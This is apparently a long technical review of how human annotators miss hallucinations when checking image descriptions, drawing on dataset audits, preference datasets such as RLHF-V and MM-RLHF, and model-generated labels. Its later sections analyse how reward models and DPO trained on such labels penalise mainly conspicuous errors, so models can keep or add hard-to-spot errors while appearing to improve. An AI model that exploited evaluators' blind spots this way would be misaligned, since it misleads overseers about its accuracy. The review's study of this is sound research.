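Differences in attention also make an annotator more likely to miss several errors together. Suppose she catches 90% of errors when alert and 50% when tired, and is tired half of the time. Her average is still 70%, but she catches all three errors 43% of the time and misses all three 6% of the time, rather than the 3% expected if her attention were constant. A colleague helps much more in this case, provided they don't get tired at the same time.

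These calculations assume that the hit rate for one error stays the same however long the text is. Neither FOIL nor the severity experiment tests this, because both used single sentences with one planted error. A longer text could lower the rate if the annotator gets tired, reads several sentences before checking the image, or becomes less careful after finding an obvious error such as the green apron. It could also raise the rate if that error makes the annotator suspicious of the rest of the text. To find out, researchers could plant the same false claim about a calendar in a one-sentence caption and in a sixty-word description, with and without the green apron earlier in the text, and compare how often people flag the claim.

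## Audits of human labels for images and hallucinations

In an audit, other people recheck annotators' labels against the same images, usually more slowly and with clearer rules. The share of labels they overturn is the estimated error rate. Ordinary datasets need this check because, unlike in studies where researchers plant errors in captions, nobody knows beforehand which labels are wrong.

An audit's estimate of an annotator's miss rate tends to be too low because auditors overlook many of the same things as annotators. For example, the annotator who had a 98% chance of catching the error about the green apron, 80% for the lemons and 32% for the calendar would catch 210 of the 300 errors in 100 descriptions that each contain all three. Of the 90 she misses, 68 are about the calendar. An auditor with the same abilities who rechecks the claims she accepted will find only about 40 of the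 90. The audit would give a miss rate of 16% (40 of the 250 known errors), but her actual miss rate is 30%.

An audited error rate is a lower bound only if the auditors don't overturn correct labels. They sometimes do, especially when the rules are vague.

### Objects labelled as present or absent

POPE, a widely used test of whether models invent objects, consists of questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" The correct answers come from MS-COCO, whose annotators labelled photographs for 80 kinds of object. POPE has three sets of questions with the answer "no", which differ in how its designers chose the absent objects. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two labellers recheck all 500 photographs in the test and agree on whether each object was visible, not visible or ambiguous.

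| Original label | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No (all three sets) | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| No, object chosen at random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No, object common in the dataset | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No, object that often accompanies those present | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels were misidentifications. The original annotators mistook a scooter for a motorcycle, parsley for broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder for an umbrella. The wrong "no" labels came from overlooking things that were hard to see, such as people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player, and a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. Many of the ambiguous cases depended on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear.

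An annotator who misidentifies an object in the image misses an error in the description, while one who overlooks an object flags a correct mention of it as an error. Most of the wrong "yes" labels involved something similar or related to the named object, so they are weak evidence about how often people accept an object when nothing like it is in the image, such as a calendar on a bare wall.

None of these percentages is a miss rate. The 9.3% is the share of "yes" labels that were wrong, whereas an error rate for absent objects would be the share of absent objects that annotators labelled as present. The difference is large because most of the 80 kinds of object are absent from any one photograph. Suppose that annotators labelled 4 kinds as present in a typical photograph and 76 as absent. Using the figures for randomly chosen objects and ignoring ambiguous cases, each photograph would have:

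- 4 × 0.769 = 3.08 kinds correctly labelled present
- 4 × 0.093 = 0.37 kinds wrongly labelled present
- 76 × 0.003 = 0.23 kinds wrongly labelled absent
- 76 × 0.984 = 74.8 kinds correctly labelled absent

The annotators would then have overlooked 0.23 of the 3.31 kinds of object that were present, or about 7%, and reported 0.37 of the 75.2 that were absent, or about 0.5%. So they were much more likely to overlook a present object than to report an absent one, even though "yes" labels were wrong far more often than "no" labels. The 7% is very rough because the 0.3% rests on only about five wrong labels. The 0.5% is too low to apply to checking descriptions, because most of the absent objects were things nobody would expect in the photograph, whereas models usually invent plausible ones.

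Correcting the labels changed which models ranked highest. Neuhaus and Hein ranked 17 models by F1, a score that falls when a model reports absent objects or overlooks present ones. InternVL2.5-26B dropped from first place to tenth, Ovis2-4B rose from third to first, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The original scores were all within five points of each other, so small changes were enough to reorder them.

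InternVL2.5-26B had benefited from the labeling mistakes because it tended to answer "yes". The published counts imply that it answered "yes" to about three quarters of the questions whose "yes" labels turned out to be wrong or ambiguous, compared with about half for Ovis2-4B. The test was meant to detect models reporting objects that weren't there, but it had been giving them points for matching annotators who had made that same mistake. On the questions about random objects, correcting the labels roughly doubled the number of false "yes" answers for most models.

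### Objects that annotators failed to mark

Object detection datasets, in which annotators draw a box around every object of certain kinds, allow a more direct estimate of miss rates. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated all or part of four such datasets. Over three rounds, people marked every object they could find in an image, seeing the earlier marks and adding whatever was missing. Two people then drew boxes, and at least 11 chose a label for each.

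To measure what was still missing, experts reviewed 600 images from each dataset, or 500 for Cityscapes, with one expert per image. They counted these shares of visible objects as missing:

| Dataset | Original labels | After re-annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

After three rounds of looking for missing objects, 4% to 12% were still unmarked. The real figures are probably higher, because nobody checked what the single expert overlooked.

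Some of these omissions are not failures of perception. In KITTI, the experts also counted objects in regions that the original annotators were meant to ignore, so the 41.5% figure is much higher than the share of objects people failed to see. Re-annotating COCO increased the number of marked objects by 40%, which suggests that the original annotators had marked only about 70% of them, yet the experts found only 13.1% missing. These results probably differ because COCO sometimes uses one label for a whole group, and the two counts treated groups differently.

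Penquitt and colleagues found 16,219 objects missing from COCO's labels, but only 2,685 of them were at least 40 pixels tall and clear enough for about 80% of annotators to agree on what they were. A model's description rarely mentions a pedestrian a few pixels tall, so the overall miss rates overstate the risk that an annotator will fail to find something a description mentions.

Suggesting a label can change which one annotators choose. This bears more directly on accepting false claims, because an annotator who checks a description has also received a suggestion. When annotators labelled a box, they saw a suggested label, which was the kind of object somebody had been looking for when they first marked it. Penquitt and colleagues had other people label some of the same boxes without a suggestion. The suggestion raised the share of people choosing that label by 16.8 percentage points for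 kitchen objects in COCO, 7.0 for Pascal VOC and 4.5 for animals in COCO, with no increase for KITTI. The size of the effect seems to depend on how ambiguous the objects are.

Penquitt and colleagues say that model rankings stayed largely stable. That is a fair description of COCO, where only neighbouring models swapped places, but on KITTI the general-purpose detector Grounding DINO rose from fourth of six to first. The three models originally ahead of it had been trained on KITTI's labels. Their scores fell from between 65 and 79 to about 27, apparently because they had learned to leave out the same objects as KITTI's annotators.

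### Trained annotators and a model that disagreed with them

ImageNet, the best-known test of image recognition, originally gave each photograph one of 1,000 labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled its 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. In 8.3% of the images, the label named the wrong thing, and another 3.8% contained nothing from the 1,000 classes. Many of these errors arose because ImageNet's creators usually took a photograph's label from the search term that had retrieved it.

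The seven new annotators had training, written definitions, suggestions from models and a group chat for difficult cases, but their first labels were still unreliable. They were initially told to label every visible object. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. Volkov and colleagues changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first glance. An audit's error rate also depends on how hard the auditors look. Even under the narrower rule, this audit found that 33.3% of images needed more than one label, whereas earlier audits had put the figure between 11.0% and 21.6%.

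Volkov and colleagues also report on a set of difficult images where the answer from GPT-4o, a model from 2024, differed from the trained annotators' answer. When the annotators looked again, they adopted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases, and concluded that they had been right in the rest.

These were hard images, chosen because the model and the annotators disagreed, so the result doesn't mean that trained annotators are wrong half of the time. The annotators also judged their own disputes, and some may have accepted a suggestion because it was plausible, as people did with COCO's kitchen objects. The comparison does show that careful people leave mistakes that a second opinion can reveal, but it misses the mistakes that the model shared with them, because those images never produced a disagreement.

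### How much a 97% accuracy rate can hide

In the audits so far, people labelled objects. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether sentences written by models were true of images, which is much closer to checking a description. The dataset has about 104,300 sentences, and annotators marked 16,800 of them as containing a hallucination. The researchers rechecked 539 sentences from 100 images and judged 97% of the labels correct.

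That leaves about 16 wrong labels, and the 97% accuracy figure doesn't show how many were missed hallucinations and how many were false alarms. If the sample resembled the whole dataset, annotators had labelled about 87 of its sentences as hallucinated. If all 16 errors were misses, the sample contained 103 hallucinations and annotators missed 16% of them, but if all 16 were false alarms, they missed none. For better models, the same overall accuracy could mean a higher miss rate. Annotators found hallucinations in only 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences, so if they had missed hallucinations in another 3%, they would have missed almost a third of the total.

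Saito and colleagues' checks were more likely to leave missed hallucinations in the labels than false alarms. They reviewed a sentence themselves if one trusted annotator or any two annotators called it incorrect, because they considered hallucinations harder to judge reliably than correct sentences. This review should remove many false alarms, but it can't catch a hallucination that nobody flagged. They also inspected the annotators' work in batches, which may have caught some of those. They excluded sentences that couldn't be judged from the image, so the 97% applies only to the clearer cases.

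### What agreement measures

Many datasets come with a measure of inter-annotator agreement instead of an audit. Agreement is cheaper to measure because it only requires several people to label the same items. The usual measures correct for chance, since two people who guessed at random would still agree fairly often:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means that annotators always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict. Chen and colleagues used ChatGPT to split the responses in MHaluBench into claims, which three annotators with graduate-level qualifications labeled with a kappa of 0.822. About half of the claims are false, judging by the scores that Chen and colleagues published for automatic detectors, so chance agreement is about 50%. Two annotators therefore gave the same label to about 91% of claims.

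Agreement was much lower for SHEEP, a dataset of 20,000 responses in four languages. Mickus and colleagues had three annotators mark the hallucinated text in each response. Annotators earned about €15 an hour and each checked roughly 1,250 responses over a month. Models wrote most of the responses, but people wrote 1,600 with deliberate mistakes. The table shows how well annotators agreed on whether a response contained any hallucination. The scores assume that chance agreement is 50%, so they are easy to convert to raw agreement rates.

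| Responses | Agreement score | Pairs of annotators who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| From models, chosen at random | 0.41 | 70.5% |
| From models, chosen with a model's help to include more hallucinations | 0.46 | 73.0% |
| Written by people with deliberate mistakes | 0.57 | 78.5% |

SHEEP's annotators may have been just as careful as MHaluBench's, but their task was harder. They judged whole responses, so a disagreement about one claim could become a disagreement about the whole response. They also had to find the claims themselves, and many of the photographs showed odd things such as three-legged cats. Scores also differed by language, with 0.32 for French and 0.50 for Chinese.

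The annotators agreed even less about which words were wrong. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition based on SHEEP, in which 27 teams built systems to find the hallucinated text. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026) reports that 80–86% of the marked characters were marked by only one of the three annotators. *SKstars at SHROOM-Visions* (Athar, Ahsan and Jung, 2026) reports that 71.2% of the marked stretches in the English training data came from one annotator, 20.7% from two and 8.1% from all three.

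These figures overstate how much the annotators disagreed about the images, because people who found the same error often marked different amounts of text, as with the grazing sheep. Ehsan and colleagues point out that some annotators also marked correct details that accompanied a wrong claim. Others marked statements that were true but hard to verify from the image, such as where a photograph was taken.

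The disagreements also followed a pattern. Ehsan and colleagues had five models look for hallucinations in the same responses. An average of 0.11 annotators had marked each character that no model flagged, compared with 2.07 for each character that all five flagged. Some errors seem to be easier to spot than others for both people and models, but the models had learned from examples of these annotators' labels and may also have picked up their habits.

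One of the competition's measures is the overlap between the text a system marks and the text that at least one annotator marked. The best systems averaged 0.51 on this measure. A system raises its score by reproducing one annotator's doubtful mark, and lowers it by marking a real error that all three annotators missed.

### Errors that everyone overlooks

Annotators can agree often because they are right or because they make the same mistakes. Suppose two annotators check 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. Each catches 70 of the false claims and never flags a true one. The table compares the results if they miss errors independently and if they miss the same ones.

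| | Independent misses | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|
| Errors both catch | 49 | 70 |
| Errors only one catches | 42 | 0 |
| Errors neither catches | 9 | 30 |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 1.00 |

The annotators are equally accurate in both cases, but the pair with the lower kappa is more useful because together they catch 91 errors instead of 70. A developer who chose the pair with higher agreement would choose the less useful one. The clustered mistakes in FOIL suggest that real annotators fall between these two cases. High agreement can still be a sign that the instructions were clear, and low agreement is a good reason to review the disputed items. Agreement on preference pairs can be misleading too, since several people can prefer the same response because none of them noticed the calendar it invented.

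SHEEP's human-written responses allow a better test, because the writers were told to put a mistake in every one. The mistake had to be discoverable from the image, though it could be in the background. An agreement score of 0.57 means that pairs of annotators disagreed on 21.5% of these responses, so with three annotators per response, they split on about 32%. At least one of the three marked nothing in each split, so annotators missed the mistake in at least 11% of all judgements.

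The true figure could be much lower, because mistakes that all three annotators missed don't reduce agreement. If all three had missed a mistake in 10% of the responses and still split on 32%, the agreement score would remain 0.57, but the miss rate would be at least 21%. Mickus and colleagues note that people often differ about what counts as a hallucination, so some of these misses may have been judgement calls. Three quarters of the responses were machine translations that people had corrected, and translation might occasionally have made a mistake less obvious.

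Adding a different kind of observer reduces shared mistakes but does not eliminate them. Volkov and colleagues used two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, because they tend to make different errors. When both models chose the same label for an ImageNet photograph, that label was still wrong 4.7% of the time, judging by the corrected labels.

Sometimes annotators can correct a label only with evidence from outside the image. ImageNet had labelled one snake as a Saharan horned viper, which looks almost identical to the American sidewinder to non-experts. More non-experts could have agreed on the wrong species. The annotators corrected the label after a reverse image search traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

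## How hallucination preference datasets collect human judgements

Auditors have mostly rechecked labels used as answers in tests. Preference datasets are used for training, and their annotators may choose between two responses, mark the false parts of one, or rewrite it.

Large companies rarely release their preference data, according to *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), so most public evidence comes from research projects. Meta's Llama 3.1 is a partial exception. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1's annotators rated responses on a 7-point scale and could edit the one they chose.

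### Choosing between two responses

In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) collected 10,000 comparisons to train a model called LLaVA-RLHF. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which here means training with a separate reward model. Each crowdworker saw an image, a conversation about it and two possible responses from the same model. Workers first judged which response had fewer hallucinations. If they called it a tie, they had to say which response was more helpful or less incorrect.

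Sun and colleagues' comparisons cost $3,000, or 30 cents each. If all the money went to one worker per comparison, it would pay for 72 seconds at $15 an hour. Ananthram and colleagues' annotators took about 5 minutes to make a rough comparison of two descriptions. Sun and colleagues don't mention training, repeat judgements or an agreement rate where they describe how they collected the preferences.

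Asking about hallucinations first is sensible, but a worker who misses one may still prefer the response that contains it. Suppose two responses describe a kitchen correctly, except that the second adds a wall calendar that isn't there. A worker who notices the error will choose the first response, but one who misses it will rate the two as tied on hallucinations and may then choose the second as more helpful because it has more detail.

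This may be one reason why models trained on human preferences tend to be wordy. Sun and colleagues observed this tendency and penalised length during training, because users may like longer answers but these tend to contain more hallucinations. Even their own example of a more helpful answer may claim more than the photograph shows. Asked where it was taken, LLaVA-RLHF names George Bush Intercontinental Airport in Houston. The reference answer is only that it is an airport in Houston, based on a slogan welcoming visitors to the city. Houston has two large airports, so the more specific answer may be a guess.

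Errors that both responses share are the easiest to overlook in this format, because finding them doesn't help the worker choose. Two responses from the same model presumably often share mistakes. If both mention four lemons, the worker has little reason to count them. She may also read one response less critically after finding an obvious error in the other. Omissions are easy to ignore too, since they matter only when she thinks the responses are equally free of hallucinations.

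### Marking the false parts

*Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (Gunjal, Yin and Bas, 2024) describes M-HalDetect, a dataset for which ten annotators marked the false parts of 16,000 descriptions. Annotators saw an image with four descriptions generated by the model InstructBLIP, and labelled stretches of text as accurate, inaccurate or analysis. "Analysis" meant interpretation, such as a remark that a street scene captures the vibrancy of urban life. Annotators could also label text "unsure", but only as a last resort.

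Gunjal and colleagues' annotators had to take a training course and score at least 85% on example tasks. That threshold may be less demanding than it sounds. About 30% of InstructBLIP's text was hallucination. If the examples were similar and were scored by the amount of text labelled correctly, an annotator who accepted everything would score 70%, and one who caught half of the false text and never flagged true text would pass with 85%. The paper reports no agreement rate, pay or time per description.

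Annotators could leave a few words unmarked when a sentence had many segments, and unmarked words counted as accurate. Annotators sometimes used this to skip punctuation, connecting words and openings such as "The image features". A claim the annotator never checked therefore looks the same in the data as one she skipped because it was obviously true.

When Gunjal and colleagues converted annotators' marks into labels for whole sentences, they counted a sentence as inaccurate if any part of it was marked "unsure". If an annotator slightly doubted a claim about a calendar, the claim would therefore count as false if she recorded her doubt and as true if she left the words unmarked.

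An annotator using this format can't stop at the first error, though she could if she only had to choose a response. Seeing four descriptions may also help, because if one mentions four lemons and another mentions five, she has a reason to count them. But if all four mention a calendar, she may be more likely to believe the image contains one.

Small errors inside mostly true phrases, such as the word "four" in the sentence about the lemons, are probably the easiest for her to overlook. She could also miss an invented object in a sentence that sounds like interpretation, such as "the calendar suggests a busy family". Annotators were supposed to mark implausible analysis as inaccurate, but this remark seems plausible to anyone who hasn't checked the wall for a calendar. They labelled only the text in the description, so they had no way to record an omission.

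### Rewriting the false parts

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked annotators to rewrite the false parts of a response and leave the rest alone, a format called segment-level correction. The original became the rejected response in a preference pair and the corrected version became the preferred one. The responses came from a model called Muffin, answering 1,400 prompts. After correction they averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, so they were much like the kitchen description, with its sixty words and three errors. (The dataset seems to have grown since, as *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023) lists it at 5,700 items.)

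Yu and colleagues chose this format because they consider overall rankings ambiguous. When two long responses are right about different things, annotators often can't agree which is better. A ranking also doesn't reveal the correct answer. If both responses misread a clock, the model can't learn the correct time from which one the annotator preferred.

Their second argument concerns what a model can learn from a pair. They divide the difference between a preferred and a rejected response into three parts:

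Y = Yp + Ys + Yn

Two separately written responses differ in the behaviour people want, such as being truthful, in superficial features that happen to go with it, such as certain words appearing more often in preferred responses, and in random variations in wording. The model therefore needs many examples to work out which differences matter. A corrected response differs from the original mainly where the annotator found an error.

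This is a good argument for using corrections as training data, but it doesn't show that annotators who write corrections find more errors. Corrections can also be ambiguous. For example, an annotator correcting "red shirt" in van Miltenburg and Elliott's example could change either the colour or the garment.

Yu and colleagues describe the corrected responses as factually optimal, which is true only if annotators found every error. If they caught 90% of the errors, the average response originally contained 2.9 errors and still had 0.3 after correction. If they caught 70%, as in the kitchen example, it originally contained 3.8 and still had 1.1. These leftover errors appear in both the preferred and the rejected response, so nothing in the pair marks them as wrong. Yu and colleagues don't report the number of annotators, their training or pay, the time per response or an agreement rate, so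 it's hard to say which detection rate is more realistic.

An annotator can easily overlook errors in this format because she doesn't have to do anything with text she leaves unchanged. She may also leave an error she can't correct, for example if she suspects the model has misread a clock but can't read it herself. She can introduce errors too, such as by miscounting the lemons in an image and changing a correct "four" to "six". Omissions are likely to remain because annotators were asked to correct hallucinated text.

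### What the corrections reveal about the errors

Of the corrections in RLHF-V, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes, 5.3% actions and 6.8% other things. These percentages cover only the errors that annotators found and changed, so they would differ from the percentages for all the model's errors if annotators missed some kinds more often than others.

For every 100 responses, annotators corrected 265 segments, of which about 27 concerned attributes such as colour. If they caught 45% of attribute errors and 90% of other errors, the responses would have contained about 324 errors, about 59 of them in attributes. Attributes would then account for 18% of the errors but only 10% of the corrections.

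Nobody has shown that this happened, but other datasets give different proportions. Wada and colleagues' annotators classed 31% of errors as attribute errors and 11% as number errors. Some of the gap must come from differences in the models, prompts and categories. Prompts alone can change the proportions a great deal. When Yu and colleagues tested Muffin on another set of questions, annotators found number errors in 26.0% of its responses and position errors in 16.4%, although the training data had contained more corrections to positions than to numbers.

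A developer who used the RLHF-V percentages to decide which errors to work on might neglect attribute errors because annotators missed many of them, even if they are common. To find out how common each kind of error is, the developer would also need to know how often annotators miss it.

### Why better training results don't prove better annotation

Yu and colleagues report that training on the 1,400 corrected responses lowered Muffin's hallucination rate by 34.8%, and that the result beat LLaVA-RLHF, which had used 10,000 comparisons. The 34.8% applies to hallucinations about objects. The share of responses with a hallucination of any kind fell by about a quarter. Both figures come from a test in which annotators marked hallucinations in answers to 146 questions. The published percentages imply these counts:

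| Model | Responses with any hallucination | Responses with an object hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Muffin before training | 109 | 49 |
| Muffin trained only on VQAv2 | 95 | 50 |
| RLHF-V with ordinary DPO | 84 | 32 |
| RLHF-V | 81 | 32 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 106 | 55 |

The second row shows the effect of training without the corrections, using only VQAv2, an older dataset of short questions about images with answers written by people. This accounted for 14 of the 28 responses by which the overall count fell. It did not reduce object hallucinations, so the corrections probably explain most of the improvement there. Ordinary DPO did almost as well as Yu and colleagues' variant, which gives corrected segments more weight.

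Comparing LLaVA-RLHF with RLHF-V cannot isolate the effect of annotation, because the two models have different image encoders and language models, and LLaVA-RLHF's training used a reward model and reinforcement learning. LLaVA-RLHF might have performed worse than RLHF-V even if its annotators had been more accurate.

Yu and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison by replacing their own data with 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's preference pairs. Training on only 200 of their corrected responses gave a similar hallucination rate. The base model therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, and the result is good evidence that corrections are efficient training data.

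Comparing a model trained on corrections with one trained on preference pairs can't show which annotators were more accurate. Annotators corrected Muffin's own responses, so the corrections dealt with mistakes that Muffin had made, whereas the preference pairs came from another model answering other prompts. A correction also carries more information than a choice. If one annotator changes "green" to "blue" and another says only that the first response is better, the correction gives the model more to learn from, even if both annotators noticed exactly the same errors.

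People also graded the final test. If they missed the same subtle errors as the annotators who corrected the training data, a model could keep making those errors without lowering its score.

### Larger datasets and stronger models

The 2023 datasets were small and used models that made many mistakes. Even GPT-4V, the strongest model in Yu and colleagues' test, hallucinated in 45.9% of its responses. More than 50 annotators and 8 experts spent two months producing the 120,000 preference pairs in *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) from about 30,000 questions. Responses to the image questions came from four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

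Annotators scored each response for faithfulness to the image, helpfulness and ethics, and gave a brief reason. They then ranked all the responses and explained the ranking. Experts checked the work periodically and sent poor annotations back to be redone.

Annotators spent an average of more than 8 minutes on each question with long answers, according to the main text, or 6 according to the appendix. They had four responses to judge per question, so they spent about two minutes at most on each response, including scoring it and giving reasons. Ananthram and colleagues' annotators needed 18 minutes for a detailed judgement. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that even skilled annotators struggle to spot small differences between long responses.

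The guidelines define faithfulness partly as agreement with "the true answer". Zhang and colleagues don't list this answer as part of the annotation screen, so annotators may have had to work it out from the image. If they did have a reference answer, it would have helped them catch the errors it covered, but it might also have led them to compare texts and look less at the image.

When all the responses were poor, annotators wrote a correct one. When the responses were equally good, annotators deliberately added errors to one to create a worse version, so the pair contains at least one error whose location is known. But if an annotator judged two responses equally good because she missed a hallucinated calendar in both, the calendar also stays in the preferred response.

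Annotators who rank several responses can easily overlook errors that all the responses share, as they can when choosing between two, and they have more text to keep in mind. The separate faithfulness score should help, because they have to consider accuracy even when one response is plainly more useful. But errors become rarer as models improve, which makes them easier to miss.

Training on MM-RLHF improved conversation and safety much more than it reduced hallucination. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the largest model that Zhang and colleagues trained, won 37.2% of its comparisons on a conversation test after training, up from 15.2%. Its hallucination rate fell from 44.0% to 41.7% on one test and stayed at 38.5% on another. These results don't show that annotators missed hallucinations, because the dataset also covered mathematics, video and safety, and annotators can prefer a response for many reasons.

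Later datasets have put more weight on safety. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes safety datasets, such as SPA-VL and Safe RLHF-V, that compare safe and unsafe responses or label helpfulness and harmlessness separately. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) uses 30,000 pairs from a general dataset, Align Anything, and another 9,369 built from a safety dataset, BeaverTails-V. Each safety pair has one safe and one unsafe response, with the safe one labelled as preferred. That label can be right even if the safe response describes an object that isn't in the image, so a large number of preference pairs doesn't necessarily mean that many people checked descriptions against images.

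### Labels written by models

Many researchers no longer ask people to find the errors, mainly because doing so is expensive. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-Tuning*, Zhou (2024) starts with an answer assumed to be correct and has GPT-4V insert plausible hallucinations into a copy. The original becomes the preferred response and the altered copy the rejected one. Nobody has to search for the inserted errors, but any error already in the original remains in both responses.

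*RLAIF-V* (2024) uses an open model, LLaVA-NeXT, to label responses from the older LLaVA 1.5. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that the method splits a response into small factual claims and has a model check each one against the image. Because every claim is checked separately, finding one error doesn't cause the others to be skipped. But the two LLaVA models are related, so they may misread some images in the same way. The method also can't detect what a response omits, because it checks only the claims the response makes.

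Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models*, produced the same kind of preference pair as RLHF-V without human annotators. GPT-4 and GPT-4V first labelled a small set of responses sentence by sentence, giving the type of each hallucination, a reason and a severity from 1 to 3. The researchers trained an open model on these labels to detect hallucinations, then had LLaVA rewrite whatever the detector flagged.

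GPT-4's labelling still depends on earlier human work. For detailed descriptions, Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the objects, attributes and positions that people had marked in each image, because this made its labels more accurate. Penquitt and colleagues found that people leave many objects unmarked in such datasets. GPT-4 could therefore mistake a true claim about an unmarked kettle for a hallucination. Sentence-level labels can also hide a second error in a sentence that already has one.

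Training on model labels has reduced hallucination about as much as training on human ones. On the Object HalBench test, Xiao and colleagues cut the rate of responses with invented objects by 76.3% using model labels, and Yu and colleagues cut it by 75.8% using human corrections. These figures don't show which labels were more accurate, because the base models, training methods and amounts of data differed, as they did when RLHF-V outperformed LLaVA-RLHF.

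Direct comparisons of human and model labels are scarce and mostly out of date. Gunjal and colleagues found that GPT-4 often missed hallucinations and penalised correct text, but its public version couldn't yet take images, so it worked from captions and object positions. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4o did much worse than human experts at comparing responses. In one of their examples, the image didn't contain the information the question asked for. GPT-4o ranked the responses anyway, while the human annotator recognised that none of them was right.

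Each of these examples is convincing, but the design of the overall comparison favours people. Zhang and colleagues tested models on 170 pairs from their dataset and treated the annotators' rankings as the correct answers. If GPT-4o correctly identified an invented calendar that the annotators had missed, its answer could be marked wrong. Their reward model beat GPT-4o on this test, but it was trained on rankings from the same annotators and could have picked up their habits.

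A newer comparison had the opposite result. In *A Dataset for Dynamic Human Preferences for Vision Language Models* (2026), GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as the majority of people on 72 of 76 prompts, and on 32 of 36 prompts whose images had boxes drawn around objects. The researchers dropped every prompt on which people didn't reach a majority, which removed the hardest cases. The questions also depended on a stated preference, so a model could do well on them and still be poor at noticing that an object, such as a calendar, is absent from an image.

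## What missed errors do to reward models and preference training

Some missed errors leave an annotator's label unchanged, while others make her prefer the worse description.

### From missed errors to wrong labels

Suppose an annotator compares two descriptions of the same photograph. She notices each error with some probability, independently of the others, and never flags a true claim. She prefers the description in which she noticed fewer errors, and picks at random if there is a tie. Real annotators also care about style and how serious an error is, but this simple model isolates the effect of missed errors.

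In the first case, one description has one error, the other has two, and the annotator notices each error 70% of the time. She picks the worse description outright if she notices the single error and misses the other two, which happens 0.7 × 0.3² = 6.3% of the time. She has a tie if she notices no errors (2.7%) or one in each description (29.4%). She breaks ties by coin flip, so she picks the worse description in half of them. In total, 6.3% + 32.1%/2, or about 22%, of her labels are wrong.

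Nearly three quarters of those wrong labels come from coin flips, so she would mislabel only 6% of pairs if she could answer "no difference". In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues gave that option to people comparing short clips of simulated robots and video games. People could also say that they couldn't compare two clips, and the researchers left those pairs out of the data.

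In the second case, the better description has two conspicuous errors, such as a green apron that should be blue, and she notices each 90% of the time. The worse description has three inconspicuous errors, such as an invented calendar on a dark wall, and she notices each 30% of the time. She now prefers the worse description 81% of the time. The 90% and 30% are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

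A developer could ask several people to judge each pair, then either take a majority vote or pool their flags by counting every error that anyone noticed. The table shows how often the worse description wins if annotators notice errors independently.

| Annotators | One error against two, majority vote | Two conspicuous against three inconspicuous, majority vote | Two conspicuous against three inconspicuous, pooled flags |
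|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 81% | 81% |
| 3 | 13% | 91% | 49% |
| 7 | 5% | 97% | 12% |

A majority vote amplifies whatever a single annotator does more often than not. When annotators usually pick the better description, the vote removes their occasional mistakes. But when the worse description's errors are hard for everyone to see, as with the most deceptive captions in FOIL, it makes the wrong answer almost certain.

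Pooling works better because only one annotator has to notice an error for it to make the list. But it also collects every annotator's false alarms. If each annotator wrongly flags 10% of true claims, seven annotators together could flag about half of the true claims, so somebody would have to recheck the list.

### Fewer visible errors, more hidden ones

A reward model trained on such labels learns to predict which description annotators will choose, so it penalises an error roughly in proportion to how often annotators notice it. In the second case, one conspicuous error lowers a description's score about as much as three inconspicuous ones. If the worse description had six inconspicuous errors instead of three, an annotator would still choose it 52% of the time.

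Training doesn't have to add inconspicuous errors, since a description without any errors still ranks above all the others. But it will probably remove conspicuous errors faster, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. Suppose a model's descriptions contain 100 errors of each kind, and training removes 60 of the conspicuous ones and 20 of the inconspicuous ones. The true number of errors falls by 40%, from 200 to 120. If annotators notice 90% of conspicuous errors and 30% of inconspicuous ones, the number they notice falls by 50%, from 120 to 60.

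Inconspicuous errors could increase if they come with something annotators like, such as detail. A model that learns to describe the background of every photograph will have more chances to invent things there. If inconspicuous errors rose from 100 to 140 while conspicuous ones fell from 100 to 40, the total would fall by 10%, but the number annotators report would fall by 35%.

### How DPO treats an overlooked error

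DPO learns from the same labels. For a vision-language model, *HII-DPO* (2026) writes the loss for one preference pair as

L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x, v) / π_ref(y⁺ | x, v)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x, v) / π_ref(y⁻ | x, v)] )

Here x is the prompt, v the image, y⁺ the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. The model being trained gives a response the probability π, and the frozen reference model gives it π_ref. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one.

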